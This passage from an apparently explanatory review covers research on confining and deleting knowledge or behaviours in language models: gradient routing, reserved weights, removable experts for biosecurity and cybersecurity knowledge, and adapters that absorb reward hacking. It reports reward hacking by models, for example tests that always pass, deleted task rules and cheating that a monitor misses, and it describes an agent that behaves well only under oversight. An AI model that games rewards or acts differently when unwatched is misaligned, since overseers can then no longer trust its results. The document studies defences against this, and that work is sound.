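| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K math problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching. But in a shorter run of 130 billion tokens, EMO again led on MMLU and trailed on the other four, so the pool probably reduces performance slightly.

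*Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a router that scores each expert by how much better it matches the current token than the average token. Compared with a standard router, it concentrated all 14 parts of speech examined on fewer experts, with the largest changes for function words such as conjunctions and prepositions. Average benchmark accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The analysis covers only grammar, so it doesn't show whether the experts also became more specialized by subject.

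### Controlling which weights a text can change

Gradient routing lets the whole model process a text but limits which weights the text can train. Cloud and colleagues multiply the training signal by a mask, usually 1 for the parts of the model that should learn from a text and 0 for the rest. To remove the forest stories, they added neurons to the model, trained it so that labeled forest stories mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted the added neurons.

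Unlike DEMix, gradient routing still worked when some labels were missing. It removed more forest knowledge than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. The extra neurons are also active on unlabeled forest stories and already help predict them, which leaves less error to train the same knowledge into the rest of the model. In DEMix, the forest expert is inactive on unlabeled stories, so it can't absorb anything from them. But gradient routing made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the share of data it was applied to.

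Cloud and colleagues' test on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, shows that deletion can be imprecise. They restricted learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to one part of the model, then deleted that part. The deletion raised prediction loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text. The damage became selective only after they repaired the model by training it on more general text, then briefly retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text.

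*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a more precise version for pretraining. The method reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the target domain and treats text according to its label.

| Label | Parts that process the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | All | Reserved weights only |
| Other domains | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved weights |
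| Uncertain | All | All |

Attention can also carry a behavior, so fine-tuning only selected experts may not isolate it. Reserving attention heads addresses this problem. The embeddings stay shared by default.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, but they tested none above 64 million parameters.

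They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For any given level of general performance, deleting these parts removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of training did, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were left out too. The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

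Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to restore the model's knowledge. The version with the deletion needed 92 million tokens, as many as the model trained without any of the four subjects needed. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's hidden states on unwanted subjects, needed only 13 million. This suggests that the deletion removed the knowledge instead of suppressing it. None of these models used mixtures of experts.

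*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends gradient routing to several removable modules in one model. One training run can then replace many runs that each leave out different data. The modules' results stayed close to those of data filtering across model sizes.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

Unlike masking during pretraining, REX can be applied to a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. It adds removable experts to the model and is meant to move hazardous knowledge into them. The researchers tested it with biosecurity and cybersecurity texts on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

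The method begins by comparing how often the router picks each expert on hazardous and on general text:

difference_i = (selection rate on hazardous text) − (selection rate on general text)

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router vectors. It also scales down the originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7, so that they compete less with the copies for hazardous text.

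Training then continues on both kinds of text, with attention, embeddings and shared experts frozen. Both kinds update the routers, but hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones. On general text, REX also sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity before the top-k choice, so the router can choose only original experts. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade because training no longer reinforces it.

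In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the new experts' weights stayed fixed after copying, so the separation must have come from the routers and from changes in the original experts. In those cases, "moving" the knowledge meant copying it to the new experts and weakening it in the original ones.

Two extra losses train the routers to use the new experts for hazardous text only. The mass loss depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

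L_mass = λ_h × max(0, τ_h − z) on hazardous text

L_mass = λ_s × max(0, z − τ_s) on general text

For Qwen3.5, the new experts' target share of the routing weight on hazardous text, τ_h, is 0.75, and the loss weight λ_h is 6. If they receive 60%, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9. On general text, the limit on their share, τ_s, is 0.02 and the loss weight is 1, so a share of 5% gives a loss of 0.03.

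The rank loss applies only to general text. It compares the highest score among the new experts, h, with the k-th highest score among the original ones, s_K:

L_rank = average over tokens of max(0, δ − (s_K − h))

The margin δ is 0.1, so a new expert that narrowly misses selection still incurs a loss. If s_K is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the loss is 0.05, which REX multiplies by 30. Penalizing near misses matters because the block on new experts applies only during this training stage. Afterwards, the router scores all the experts on every token and has to keep the new ones out of general text without the block.

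Routing became much more separate, but some overlap remained. The new experts' share of the routing weight on biosecurity text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, which had much less training data, it reached 35–47%. On general text, it was still as high as 20% in one case.

### What remains after removing the experts

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Removing the new experts left much of this knowledge in place, so they also lightly applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the experts in three early layers. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in percent. "Fine-tuning" means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material.

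| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup of the original model, without REX | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning with the new experts reattached and then removed | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| The same, after fine-tuning without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
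| Cleanup of the original model, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Removing the new experts alone eliminated between a sixth and about a third of the accuracy above guessing. The rest of the knowledge was in the original experts or in parts that REX doesn't train, such as attention. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3, while removing the same number of random original experts lowered it only to 78.9.

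Putting the new experts back after the cleanup raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. These experts hold enough knowledge to restore the ability, but other parts of the model may hold that knowledge too. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned models without the new experts, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their pre-cleanup scores. The cleanup apparently suppressed the remaining knowledge in those two models instead of erasing it.

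REX's best results after fine-tuning depend on keeping the new experts attached during fine-tuning. The router can then send related text to them, and the developer can remove them along with whatever they learned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts. Fine-tuning without them therefore better shows what that person could recover. Scores in that case still stayed 16 points below those of models that had received only the cleanup.

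The cybersecurity results after fine-tuning were better, though the original models also knew less. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and was 27.3% after fine-tuning with the experts attached. Fine-tuning without them raised it to 35.9%.

Removing biosecurity knowledge also lowered scores in related subjects. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

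### From subjects to dispositions

EMO ties its expert pools to documents, and a careless medical answer and a careless financial answer would normally appear in different documents. REX relies on the router to detect hazardous text, and carelessness is harder to detect from the input. Neither method has an obvious way to gather carelessness from all subjects into one set of experts.

Gradient masks don't have this limitation, because a developer can label careless answers on any subject. But finding all of them is difficult, and a developer who could do so could leave them out of the training data instead. Masking is therefore most useful when a few labeled examples are enough to capture the rest.

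Cloud and colleagues tested this in a small reinforcement-learning experiment. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers want it to go to the diamond. In some episodes, the training program can't detect which of the two the agent reached. The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to go to the diamond only when there is oversight.

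The agent's network has two experts and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the agent reaches a diamond under oversight, training updates only the diamond expert and the gate, which learns to favor that expert. When the agent reaches a ghost under oversight, training does the same for the ghost expert. In all other episodes, training updates the whole network.

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent by penalizing it for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarding it for any other finish. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight but head for nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing, the researchers could use the diamond expert alone, and the agent went to diamonds even without oversight. At 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods at 30%.

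Misbehaving only when unwatched is a sort of disposition, but this example involves two objects on a tiny grid. Cloud and colleagues note that the method also requires the network to behave coherently after losing a part, which not all networks do.

### Confining reward hacking in language models

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its method, GRAFT, freezes a language model and adds two small networks, called adapters, beside the feed-forward network in each layer. A monitor checks the model's answers for cheating. Training on flagged answers updates only the "forget" adapter, while training on all other answers updates both. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

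They also train the remaining "retain" adapter by itself on separate tasks that don't allow cheating. Without this step, training would never directly test how the model performs once the other adapter is gone.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return its solution and a program that tests it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

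When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but deleted the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, up to 38% of answers contained such a test before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, and almost none contained any kind of cheating afterwards. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The drop in cheating depended on masking, since a model with the same adapters but no masks still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the researchers deleted one adapter.

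This experiment does not test whether the forget adapter can absorb cheating that the monitor misses, because the other kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training. Ward and colleagues suggest that training gave the model little incentive to explore them once the simplest one earned full reward.

Their experiments with SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, are more informative on this point. In one of six simple environments, the model earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to answers about color, and the monitor did not detect "indeed". Penalties taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT reduced both the cheating the monitor could detect and the cheating it couldn't, though in these experiments the researchers also applied some penalties while training the retain adapter.

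Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding examples, half of which contained cheating. They labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, compared with cheating rates of roughly 30% for the original model and 80% for one trained with the adapters but without masks. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the differences between methods were unclear. The researchers ran each method only once.

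The coding tasks were new to the model, so GRAFT prevented a tendency from carrying over to unfamiliar cases. But all the tasks involved coding, and a forget adapter trained on insecure code might not capture the broader hostility of emergent misalignment. Ward and colleagues found that the forget adapter sometimes produced other kinds of cheating in other environments, which is encouraging but doesn't show that such an adapter would capture that hostility.

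GRAFT can also fail if the model ends up only cheating during training, because it then never practices the real task. The forget adapter can learn useful skills from unflagged answers, and those skills are lost when the adapter is removed. It may also miss cheating that looks too different from the flagged examples.

The adapters resemble shared experts more than routed ones because, like shared experts, they process every token during training. The monitor checks the finished answer before the training procedure selects which weights to change, so no router has to detect cheating in advance.
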